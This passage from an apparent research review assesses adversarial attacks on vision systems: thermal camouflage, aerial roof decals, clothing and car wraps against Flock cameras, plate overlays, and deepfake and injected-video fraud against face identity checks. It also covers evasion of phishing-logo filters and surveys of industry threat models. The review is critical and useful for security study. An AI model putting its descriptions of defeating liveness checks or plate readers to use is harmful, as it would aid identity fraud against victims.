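The optimised coat lost six to ten percentage points between simulation and reality, far less than the painted faces in the camouflage experiment by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. A likely reason is that large dark squares have no fine detail or exact colours for a printer and camera to distort. But above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulation is nearly as warm as the body, so the squares fade from the picture.

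The coat worked from all angles, although less well from the side. When the wearer faced the camera, it worked at three to ten metres. These results put the study at the third stage of the ladder, but the physical tests used only one camera model. Zhu and colleagues report that a version optimised against several detectors also worked well on detectors it had not been designed for.

The study did not test the fourth stage because it scored each frame separately. If the detector finds the wearer in 20 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, a tracker that requires three detections in a row will start a track after 155 frames on average, or about five seconds at 30 frames a second. A wearer who keeps turning would probably be found sooner, because detections would cluster when the coat's weaker sides face the camera.

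Zhu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the model was at least 70 per cent confident, and found the attack less successful at lower thresholds. Operators of a guarded site might choose a lower threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer people. An ordinary camera beside the thermal one would also show a person in a normal coat.

### Decals seen from the air

Drones pose a different problem for anyone trying to hide a vehicle, because a pattern on its roof takes up very little of the picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much of the pattern survives. If a decal is s metres wide and has R cells across, and each image pixel covers g metres of ground, the number of cells that fall within one pixel's width is

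ρ = Rg / s

In the paper's example, a decal two metres wide has 256 cells across and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so each pixel is about 7.2 cells wide (ρ ≈ 7.2). The camera therefore records the decal's 65,536 cells in only about 1,300 pixels. Each pixel averages the cells it covers, so the finer detail is lost even with a better printer.

Shrestha and colleagues built this limit and the colours of a real printer into the optimisation. They measured the colours by printing and scanning a chart. They tested the decals in simulated aerial pictures and compared each one with a control of the same size. On the four object detectors, the optimised decal's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than the control's. Most of the small effect therefore came from simply having an object on the roof.

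Results varied much more among models that label every pixel. With the measured printer colours, average success ranged from 1.7 to 77.5 per cent across six such models, before subtracting the effect of the control. An attacker who doesn't know which model a drone operator uses can conclude very little from the highest figure.

To test why a single decal is so weak, the researchers also computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated pictures, and all 24 succeeded. A single decal designed for all vehicles succeeded in ten of the 24 pictures. A driver cannot change the decal for every frame, so only the second result is relevant to an actual attack.

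Finally, the researchers printed decals and photographed them. They detected no transfer to the physical world, but their test was too small to rule it out. Its upper bound on the success rate was 13.3 per cent, above the 12.1 per cent that the simulation had predicted. For comparison, 21 independent trials without a success would give about the same bound at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers attempted the second and third stages but demonstrated success only at the first.

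Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies of overhead detection that also found physical attacks much weaker than digital ones, and one that reported success with patches on and near cars. Operators have little reason on this evidence to treat roof decals as a proven threat, though the decals may sometimes work.

### From face paint to clothes on sale

People were trying to confuse cameras before most of this research. The artist Adam Harvey developed computer vision dazzle, which uses styling to change the pattern of light and dark that software uses to detect a face. According to Adam Harvey Studio, the first designs targeted Viola-Jones, a then-popular face detector that compares the brightness of neighbouring areas, such as the eyes and cheeks. Neural networks learn their own features, so a design that defeats Viola-Jones may not affect them. The studio presents dazzle as a method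 that has to be adapted to the algorithm, so copying an old look may give no protection.

Commercial clothing has the same problem on a larger scale, because customers rarely know which software a camera uses. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* reported in 2019 that Thys and colleagues at Leuven had tested their well-known patch only on a rigid board. A shirt folds and stretches, which can distort the pattern.

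Face recognition vendors dispute the clothing sellers' claims, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. One vendor, NtechLab, says in Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* that its system still works on people wearing such clothes. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues that the sellers should have to prove their claims and warns that the clothes may be mostly "security theater", because nobody has tested them seriously.

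Some designers want to add false data instead of hiding anyone. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* (Tom's Guide) reports that Kate Rose presented clothes printed with imitation number plates at the hacker conference Def Con. This is an appearing attack. If a plate reader records the clothes as vehicles, its log gains false entries, but the wearer's own car remains in it.

### Jordan's number-plate overlay

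A number-plate reader first finds the plate in the picture and then reads its characters, and an attacker can try to disrupt either step. In 2025 the YouTuber Benn Jordan made an overlay of faint noise for a plate and tested it on open plate-reading software. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes the noise as invisible, so the overlay, unlike a wrapped car, need not attract attention.

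A test on open software cannot establish the claim in the title of *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), a page by the campaign group DeFlockILM. Open software lets an experimenter make unlimited attempts and see the result each time. A police camera may use a different model, and it photographs plates on moving vehicles, at an angle and sometimes at night.

Making a camera misread a plate may not be enough to escape a search. In Schneier on Security's account of Flock, a person who trains officers explains that police want an alert when any of the characters on their list match, because they sometimes have only part of a plate. The officer is then supposed to compare the picture with the wanted plate. An overlay that changes two characters could still produce an alert, and the officer would see the real plate in the photograph. The overlay could also put an innocent driver's number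 in the log.

Repeated trips make hiding harder still. American roads have more than 100,000 plate readers, most of them made by Flock, according to The Next Web's *Flock's surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026). A commuter who passes ten readers a day with an overlay that works nine times out of ten would appear in the log once a day on average. That may be enough to reveal a regular journey, though not every stop.

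### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Bill Swearingen, an American security professional, designs patterns for clothes and cars in a project called noRecognition. A program generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and changes it if the software still finds the object. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the program ran about 31 million tests over the previous year. According to Swearingen, it produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

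Swearingen's 31 million tests were digital, and their number shows how long he searched rather than how often a finished shirt works. It also matters whether one pattern defeated all 11 detectors or each detector needed its own, because a person in the street passes unknown cameras and cannot change shirts for each one. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for a single pattern that works across many models at once.

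Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies cannot train their models on them, and Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, notes that the project discloses little about how its patterns work. Secrecy makes sense for staying ahead of vendors, but Swearingen is also selling clothes, and his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Person detection and face recognition are also different problems, according to the podcast's notes, so a shirt that hides a body from a person detector still leaves the face uncovered for a face recognition model.

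The car test is more informative because it used a commercial camera. For a demonstration at Def Con in August 2026, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. Carscoops wrote in the headline of *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) that Flock's cameras could not recognize it as a car.

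Donut Media's own footage supports a narrower claim. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), published in September, describes three conditions:

- Without a wrap, the camera was more than 90 per cent confident that it saw a vehicle.
- With the body wrapped, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.
- With the windows covered as well, the camera did not trigger.

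Swearingen explained that the camera does not save a photograph when its confidence is below 75 per cent, so the team counted a test as a success when the camera did not trigger. Carscoops attributes the earlier failures to other features the camera uses, including the wheels and the car's heat. Bitdefender's report of the demonstration also mentions difficulty with the wheels.

Neither Carscoops nor TechSpot gives the number of passes, the speed or the distance. If the final arrangement succeeded on its only pass, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The team also did not compare the optimised pattern with a plain wrap or a random pattern. Covering the windows hides some of a car's most recognisable parts, so a plain cover might have had some of the same effect, as random pixels did in Bagley and colleagues' tests.

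This is a second-stage test on the ladder, but unlike most such studies it used a commercial camera. The team had another advantage over an ordinary driver, because it could see the camera's confidence and keep adding material until the camera failed to trigger. The final version would also be very hard to drive because the wrap blocked the view through the side windows.

### What remains after the software misses a car

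Reports differ on whether the camera kept a picture of the Toyota. Bitdefender states that the camera recorded the car but the detection software logged nothing. According to Swearingen's account in Carscoops, a car below the threshold leaves no saved photograph. Police can review a continuous recording after a crime even if the detector missed the car, but if the camera saves only what its detector finds, a successful hiding attack also leaves no image for a person to check.

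Cameras that watch people usually leave footage that someone can review later. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) explains that people wearing Swearingen's clothes would still appear on video, although software might struggle to identify or follow them. This suits someone who objects to automatic tracking, but it helps a burglar much less, because a detective would search the footage by eye.

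A plate reader can also follow a car whose plate it cannot read. Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) describes searches that use features such as decals and racks. An adversarial wrap is also a distinctive feature, so if any camera does detect the car, perhaps because it uses a different model or has another angle, investigators can search for the pattern. Carscoops says human witnesses could also pick this Toyota out of a million cars.

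An overlay on the plate avoids that problem but leaves the car's make, colour and damage visible. A combination of common features might match hundreds of cars in a city, but if only one of them passed the scene at the right time, hiding the plate number would not protect its driver for long.

### Laws against obscuring plates

Drivers who hide their plates also face a legal risk that people in patterned shirts generally do not. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes bans attaching material to or around a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with recording its details. An amendment in force since 1 October 2025 turned a knowing violation from a traffic infraction into a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail.

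Because this section of the law mentions detectability and recording, it probably covers an overlay that a person can read but a camera cannot. The offence does not depend on how long the overlay works against a particular model, so a driver can risk jail for a pattern that stopped working after a software update. The section concerns plates, so it does not cover clothing or a car wrap that leaves the plate untouched.

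Florida's new penalty is more likely to deter someone who only wants to keep an ordinary journey private than a criminal who already risks a long sentence. Such a criminal may care little about a misdemeanour and can steal another car's plate, which works against every plate reader without any machine learning.

### Privacy and police work

Most people who publish these methods say their aim is privacy. Jordan compares driving in a city full of plate readers to having a GPS tracker secretly attached to the car. Swearingen says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. He accepts that cameras can help when a crime occurs, but objects to private companies adding identity tracking and selling the data. The artist Simon Weckert made a camouflage shirt in response to Berlin's first police-run object-recognition cameras. He told 404 Media, in *This Digital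 Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, that software that detects people lying on the ground could single out the homeless.

Police want complete records because an investigator may start with only a few characters of a plate or a description of a car, and a missing entry could be the one that places a suspect near the scene. The log includes protesters and kidnappers alike, and a pattern that keeps cars out of it would hide both.

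Tech Policy Press' *Unless Flock Is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* notes that several commentators call Flock a vital crime-fighting tool, but argues that no real evidence connects plate readers to major falls in crime. Plate readers could still help detectives solve particular cases without changing the overall crime rate.

Opponents have also tried to block or break the cameras. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says people with concerns should go to their city council, and many have. According to the campaign group DeFlock, cited in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), at least 100 cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. A cancelled contract keeps all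 drivers out of that city's future records, whether or not they put a pattern on their car.

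## Attacks recorded by courts, police and security teams

Unlike YouTubers who drive a wrapped car past a police camera, thieves who get past a face check don't publish the result. Their attacks usually become public only when police make an arrest, a court publishes a ruling or a security team finds traces in its logs. The most detailed accounts concern identity checks, where a successful attacker gains something to sell.

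### Prepared videos in place of the camera

In 2018 two people in Shanghai, surnamed Wu and Zhou, began using other people's faces to get into the local government's tax system. They bought personal data and high-resolution photographs on the black market, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. They then animated the photographs so each face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth, movements that an active liveness check may request.

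MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) calls the next step a camera hijack. When the app requests live video, the phone supplies a prepared file, which makes this an injection attack. The face comparison correctly matched the video to the person whose identity Wu and Zhou had bought, but the liveness check wrongly accepted an animated photograph as a live person. Once inside the system, they used a shell company to send fake tax invoices to supposed clients.

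Accounts differ on how much the pair gained. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, while MITRE says the pair collected $77 million. Biometric Update, which relies on the newspaper, says the pair "netted" 500 million yuan and converts this to the same US$76.2 million. 500 million yuan is $76.2 million at 6.56 yuan to the dollar and $77 million at 6.49, so MITRE's figure is probably the same total converted at a slightly different rate, not separate evidence of what the pair earned.

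The newspaper's reading makes more sense. A business can use a false invoice to claim tax relief on a purchase it never made, so the invoice is worth only part of the amount printed on it. Whoever sells the invoice receives a fee. If Wu and Zhou had charged 5 per cent, for example, invoices for 500 million yuan would have earned them about $3.8 million. Their real income is unknown. Shanghai authorities announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted the two, but Biometric Update does not explain how investigators found them.

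According to the same report, online services for defeating face checks cost 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38. The equipment for Cao and colleagues' coloured-light attack cost just under $38, so even then a fraudster could buy a ready-made bypass for about the same amount or less.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court recently published a case that resembles the Shanghai one but involved newer software. 马, 于 and 王 (2026) describe it in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, a report for China National Radio. Two people surnamed Zhang and Wang took phone numbers, profile pictures and identity details from a foreign social media app. They turned the pictures into liveness videos with face-swapping software, and used a virtual camera app on their phone to supply these videos whenever a shopping platform required a face check.

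The pair logged in to other people's shopping accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping cart contents, which buyers could use to write convincing scam messages. They also passed identity checks on behalf of paying customers. The court ruled at first instance that they had infringed the personal information rights of a large, unspecified group of people and harmed the public interest. The radio report does not state how many accounts were involved, how much the two earned or how they were caught.

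Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told the radio station why platforms miss such videos. Most attackers have a real photograph of the victim, so the face comparison passes, and recent AI models can also imitate the requested movements and even the coloured reflections that some checks look for. The platform's app cannot guarantee that a picture came from the camera if the phone is a cheap model or its owner has removed the built-in protections. The platform's servers could analyse the video more thoroughly, but not for every login. At a tenth of a cent per analysis, checking ten million logins a day would cost $10,000, and the platform may earn nothing from most of them.

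Banks can spend more per customer because they have more to lose. An employee of a large bank told Ma and colleagues that the bank's remote checks also examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth. Zhang advises the public to turn on a second factor, such as a code sent by text message, so that a false face alone does not open the account.

### Forged documents that match the face

An attacker can also change the picture that the system compares the face with. MITRE describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He put stolen personal details and photographs of himself in various wigs on fake driving licences. He then took a selfie in the matching wig to open each account with ID.me, the company that checked identities for the state.

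The face comparison was right every time, because both pictures showed the same man. The document check wrongly accepted the forged licences. Document checks also did worst in the Homeland Security tests. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million, an average of nearly $19,000 per claim filed. The state's employment department and ID.me eventually noticed and reported the fraud. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

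Comparing each applicant's face with all the others might have caught him much earlier. A wig leaves the eyes and nose uncovered, so the faces on his accounts should have matched closely. But ID.me would have had to review honest applicants who resembled somebody else in the database.

In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia after his face-changing AI software failed, as Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reports. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he is accused of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates. The holder of a certificate can sign contracts and deal with public authorities online in the name of the person it identifies. Police believe he planned to use the certificates for financial fraud.

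Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account, in *Дипфейк дал сбой на секунду*. Applicants had to make a video call, in which an employee compared their face with the photograph on their identity document. The suspect allegedly held up forged documents with altered photographs while software changed his face to match each photograph in real time. He used coloured lamps to imitate the shine of the documents' security features. In one call the software lagged, the fake face disappeared for about a second, and the employees saw another man's face.

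This attack targeted a check done by people, and one of them noticed the failure. An automated system that examined only a few frames could have missed that second. But Antipov notes that the police have not revealed how many of the 38 applications led to a certificate, so the employees may have accepted some of the earlier calls.

The suspect had also prepared for checks other than face recognition. Investigators linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, with most of the lines registered to stolen identities. He could use a separate line for each identity to receive confirmation codes as if he were the victim. A second factor therefore offers less protection when the attacker opens a new account and supplies the phone number himself.

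### Tools for sale

Wu and Zhou had to find their own way to replace the camera's picture, or pay somebody who could, but fraudsters can now get software that does it. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found a toolkit for Android phones that makes false photographs and videos appear to come from a live camera. The discovery shows that somebody expected demand for such software. Researchers would have to test the toolkit on identity checks, as iProov did with its own injection attack, to measure how well it works.

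In October 2024, security researchers at Cato CTRL described ProKYC, a tool marketed to criminals who want to open accounts at financial services such as cryptocurrency exchanges. According to MITRE, it produces both a false identity document and a matching selfie video. Because the face on the document can be artificial, the account need not be in the name of a real person who might discover it and complain.

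Interest in such services seems to be growing. *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports the rise in connection with scams where fraudsters pose as an employee's boss. The number of conversations is a poor measure of attacks on identity checks, though, because the same tools are used for several kinds of fraud and one seller can advertise many times.

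### MITRE's incidents and exercises

MITRE labels every case in its catalogue as an incident or an exercise. Exercises are demonstrations by researchers and red teams, such as MITRE's own attack on a face identification service. Incidents are events outside a planned test, and their entries also name whoever reported them. The July 2026 release contains 68 cases, of which 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. Ten of the 68 involve systems that analyse images, five of each kind:

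| Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Shanghai tax system: replaced camera feed | Microsoft product: automatically altered images |
| ID.me: forged licences and wigs | Face identification service: physical pattern |
| Phishing filter: altered logos | Android apps: backdoors in their models |
| ProKYC: deepfake tool on sale | Mobile identity checks: injected face swap |
| Clearview AI: exposed code and data | Google Photos: models copied from the app |

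Some cases labelled "incident" do not record an attack for gain. In the Clearview AI case, researchers found that anyone could register for the company's private code repository, which held credentials and gave access to 70,000 video samples. An intruder could have tampered with the training data, but MITRE does not report that anyone did. The ProKYC entry describes what a buyer could do with the tool, not a particular theft.

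Only three of these incidents, in Shanghai, in California and on phishing pages, were attempts to deceive an image system for gain. None of them used a computed adversarial pattern. Two of the exercises used an optimised pattern or automated changes to an image, so the methods researchers demonstrate differ from those criminals are known to have used.

Three cases are a very small sample. The catalogue is incomplete because it depends on companies and researchers who are willing to describe attacks, and their interest has moved to chatbots and AI agents. Of the 33 most recently numbered cases, only the one about Google Photos concerns image analysis. The Hangzhou and Spanish cases became public after the July release.

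Companies also describe the same fraud in different ways. If one bank logs a face swap through a virtual camera as a deepfake and another logs it as an injection attack, nobody can add up their figures. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a classification of selfie fraud in September 2026 to give the industry a common language. Common terms would make future counts more comparable, but the counts would still omit undetected attacks.

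### Logos that a phishing filter misses

Security companies see far more attacks on image filters than courts see on face checks. A phishing page imitates the login page of a well-known company to steal passwords. One kind of filter takes a picture of the page and compares its logo and layout with those of known brands. If the page looks like a bank's but has a different web address, the filter blocks it. To get past the filter, the attacker has to change the logo enough to mislead it while keeping the brand recognisable to visitors.

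*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) includes phishing pages from the logs of a commercial phishing detector among its three case studies. The paper's website (2023) provides screenshots of 100 pages that the researchers call "evasive". The attackers appeared to have altered the logos by hand. They blurred or cropped them, for instance, or wrote the company's name in a different typeface.

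These tricks defeated the model that recognises brands but not the whole detector. MITRE explains that the detector combines several image models, including one that looks for login forms, and that the other components still flagged the pages. The proportion could differ among all phishing pages, because a page that evaded every component would be less likely to appear in a collection of known phishing pages.

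A sample of 100 can also miss a rare method. If 2 per cent of evasive pages carried a computed pattern, a random sample of 100 would have about a 13 per cent chance of including none of those pages. The case study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else.

A newer and far larger measurement supports the first point. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* tested popular detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites, and some models that had been highly accurate on curated test collections did notably worse.

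The researchers found three main ways attackers evade the detectors. Some attackers interfere with the steps around the model. For example, a page could show its logo only after the detector has taken a screenshot. Others imitate a harmless logo or use simple methods such as leaving the logo out. One page replaced the name "facebook" with capitals in another font.

Phishing kits also automate the variation, changing layouts, backgrounds, logos and colours almost without limit, according to Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*. Push Security sells protection against phishing, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but an attacker who sends many variations can succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. If each random variation has an independent 1 per cent chance of evading a filter, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 will get through. The attacker does not need to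 know anything about the model or learn which version worked.

### Altered advertising pictures

Sellers of illegal sexual services face a similar problem on social media, where filters remove explicit pictures. In 2019 Yuan and colleagues searched about four million social media images and found more than 4,000 promotional pictures that advertisers had altered to get past the filters. The noise and distortion were easy to see, but the advertisers had no reason to hide them because viewers only had to recognise what was on offer and read the contact details.

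That is about one picture in a thousand, and it is a minimum because the researchers could count only the pictures their method detected. Still, it is probably the clearest evidence that people outside research altered images in large numbers to deceive a neural network.

Tests from the same year help explain why simple changes were enough. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) found that ordinary random noise could defeat the pornography filters of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One of its attacks got 54 per cent of the altered pictures past Microsoft's filter, the weakest of those tested. An advertiser in 2019 could therefore get past a filter with an ordinary photo editor, given some time. Vendors have had seven years to improve these products, so the rates are weak evidence of how well filters work today.

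### Why thieves seldom need gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues use such evidence to argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They want researchers to include the resources an attacker needs in their threat models, because an attack with a higher success rate can still be the worse choice if it takes weeks to develop.

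Suppose each successful attack earns $1,000. A simple trick works 30 per cent of the time, and a computed pattern works 60 per cent of the time but costs $2,000 to develop. Both cost the same to use. The pattern earns an extra $300 per attempt on average, so the attacker recovers the development cost after seven attempts. If the simple trick already works 58 per cent of the time, the pattern earns only $20 more per attempt and the attacker needs 100 attempts, by which time the vendor may have updated the model. Whether attackers compute a pattern therefore depends on how well the simple trick works and how long the pattern remains effective.

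Impersonators also have a more specific reason to avoid faint noise. To use it, they need a photograph of the target and a way to inject the altered picture. An attacker who has the photograph and can inject video can show the target's own face instead, as the attackers did in Shanghai and Hangzhou. The target's face also passes a human reviewer who compares it with the document, whereas the noise leaves the attacker's face visible.

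Computed patterns would become more useful if platforms got better at recognising deepfakes. A fraudster could then add noise to a face-swapped video so that the deepfake detector missed it, while the swapped face still passed the face comparison. None of the recorded cases involved this, and the attackers evidently did not need it.

The same thesis appears in research on software that detects network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. The reasons it gives are that outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or get answers to queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

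These reasons apply only partly to face recognition. A fraudster can try a transfer attack or practise on the bank's own app, and can change pixels much more freely than a network attacker can change the fields of a message. The lack of recorded gradient attacks on networks is therefore weak evidence that attackers will not use them against identity checks.

Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. This takes more trials than following a gradient but can produce the same kind of adversarial example. Cao and colleagues' search for colours and Swearingen's pattern program work in a similar way. A defender who prepares only for blurred logos could miss attacks made without gradients.

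### Attacks that leave no record

The thesis relies on attacks that somebody noticed, and crude attacks are easier to notice. If criminals made 900 crude attacks and 100 subtle ones, and investigators identified 20 per cent of the crude ones and 1 per cent of the subtle ones, the records would contain 180 crude attacks and one subtle attack. Subtle methods would account for about one in 180 recorded attacks, when their true share is one in ten.

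There are also few detailed cases. None of the five described here (Shanghai, Hangzhou, California, Murcia and the phishing pages, taken as one case) involved a computed pattern. Even if they were a random sample of recorded attacks, the true share involving such patterns could be as high as 45 per cent. The share is probably much lower because a thief gains little from using a pattern, but the five cases alone don't establish that.

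Repetition increases the chance of discovery. If a face-swapping program had a 3 per cent chance of failing visibly in each call, it would have about a 69 per cent chance of failing at least once in 38 calls. Court records may therefore include more greedy or careless attackers, such as the California fraudster, who filed at least 180 claims, than attackers who stopped early.

Courts, police and security teams are more likely to record impersonation than evasion. When a thief impersonates a real customer, that customer may notice missing money and complain, and the bank will investigate even if the altered picture seemed normal. Evading a watch list leaves no such victim, and the camera operator sees only an ordinary passer-by or an empty log, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Records of identity fraud are therefore incomplete, but the lack of records about hiding from cameras is almost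 no guide to how often people try it.

An investigation may also establish that an account was fraudulent without establishing how the attacker passed the face check. Companies that keep the submitted images could investigate this later by running the same pairs of faces through several other models. A transfer attack often fails on some models, so a pair that one model accepted but the others clearly reject would be worth examining. Ordinary errors would also cause such disagreements, and the check would miss an injected video of the victim's real face because the models would agree on it.

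The evidence could change quickly once somebody sells a tool for computed attacks. Buyers of the Android toolkit do not need to know how to replace a camera feed, and users of a tool for adversarial patterns would not need to know how the patterns are computed. Only the developer would have to pay for the research, and could recover the cost from hundreds of customers.

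## Surveys of the organisations that run these systems

People who build and run machine learning systems may know of attacks that never reached a court or a public catalogue. They also know details that outsiders can only guess, such as how many pictures a stranger may submit and whether the software returns a score. Most surveys ask them about machine learning in general, so few of the answers concern face recognition or object detection.

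### Microsoft's interviews in 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government.

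Each organisation could name only one attack as the most damaging. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose the physical kind, which includes printed patches. But an attack that every organisation considered second most damaging would also have scored zero. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no products such as cars or drones. The result therefore doesn't show what carmakers or camera operators fear. Publicity may also have influenced the ranking. The researchers think poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abuse from Twitter users within a day.

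Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine learning. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, and the votes for the worst attack add up to 29, so the exact counts may not be reliable. Five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, thought such attacks looked "futuristic". Ten organisations rented their machine learning from a supplier, and one respondent expected the supplier to make it robust.

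### Why few teams prepare

Later interviews suggest that many developers do not see attacks on models as separate from other security problems. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, two of whom worked in computer vision. A participant might start a sentence talking about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys. Evasion is the usual term in these surveys for fooling a finished model with an altered input. A team that encrypts its data may believe it has dealt with adversarial examples, but encryption does not protect a model against a printed patch.

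Training and priorities probably contribute. Of the 14 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had studied machine learning and about half had studied security. Thirteen said their company checked its models for performance, but only six said it checked them for security. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, an online survey by Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, also found low awareness of security among practitioners. The start-up developers were, however, ahead of most academic work in thinking about whole workflows with several components, since researchers usually attack a single model.

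For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners why they considered evasion relevant or irrelevant. The most common reason for considering it irrelevant was that an attacker could not reach the input data (11 replies), followed by features of the particular application (10) and doubt that anyone would have a motive (7). These reasons can be sound. However, five replies discussed training data, which evasion does not affect, and six people who considered evasion relevant thought of it as an ordinary model failure rather than a security problem.

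The way researchers ask about attacks affects how much concern they find. Grosse and colleagues asked for the most pressing security challenge before naming any attack, and only three replies mentioned evasion. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, described each attack before asking industry workers to rate it. Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack, in which training data would delete the model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks on average, but some still reported high concern. High ratings may therefore partly reflect a willingness to agree that something sounds dangerous.

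### What an outsider can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, who each described one AI project between April and July 2023. It compares their answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. The table shows how many respondents gave third parties the access that each attack needs, with evasion split into white-box and black-box forms.

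| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs only | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
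| Attribute inference (learning properties of the training data) | The model itself | 4.8% |

The white-box experiments that dominate early research on face recognition therefore assume access that about one respondent in 25 allows. Attackers may still be able to learn more about a system than this low share implies, because nearly half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who works out which public model a vendor started from gains grey-box knowledge, which made patterned glasses far more effective in Tong and colleagues' tests.

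Poisoning may also be easier than the table suggests. Among respondents who kept their training data closed to outsiders, more than half still used some public data. An attacker could try to plant altered pictures on a website where such a company collects data, without breaking into the company.

For black-box attacks, the number of queries matters as much as access itself. Grosse and colleagues set the limits that respondents reported beside the needs of 11 published black-box evasion attacks:

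| Queries | Attacks that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000, but limited | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

They conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query counts that few companies allow, and recommend more work on attacks that need under 100 queries. The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. At least 24 per cent of respondents allow that many. Reducing the attack to a handful of queries would extend it to at most another 20 per cent of respondents.

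The same figures give a rough idea of how widely the attacks on commercial face recognition could apply. Cao and colleagues' search for coloured light and Kim and colleagues' method of building faces from scores each took between 10,000 and 25,000 queries for a first target. Between 17 and 24 per cent of respondents would allow enough queries for either attack. A company can lower its limit at any time, as Grosse and colleagues point out, and an attacker can open several accounts, so a vendor should not treat the limit as proof that its model is safe.

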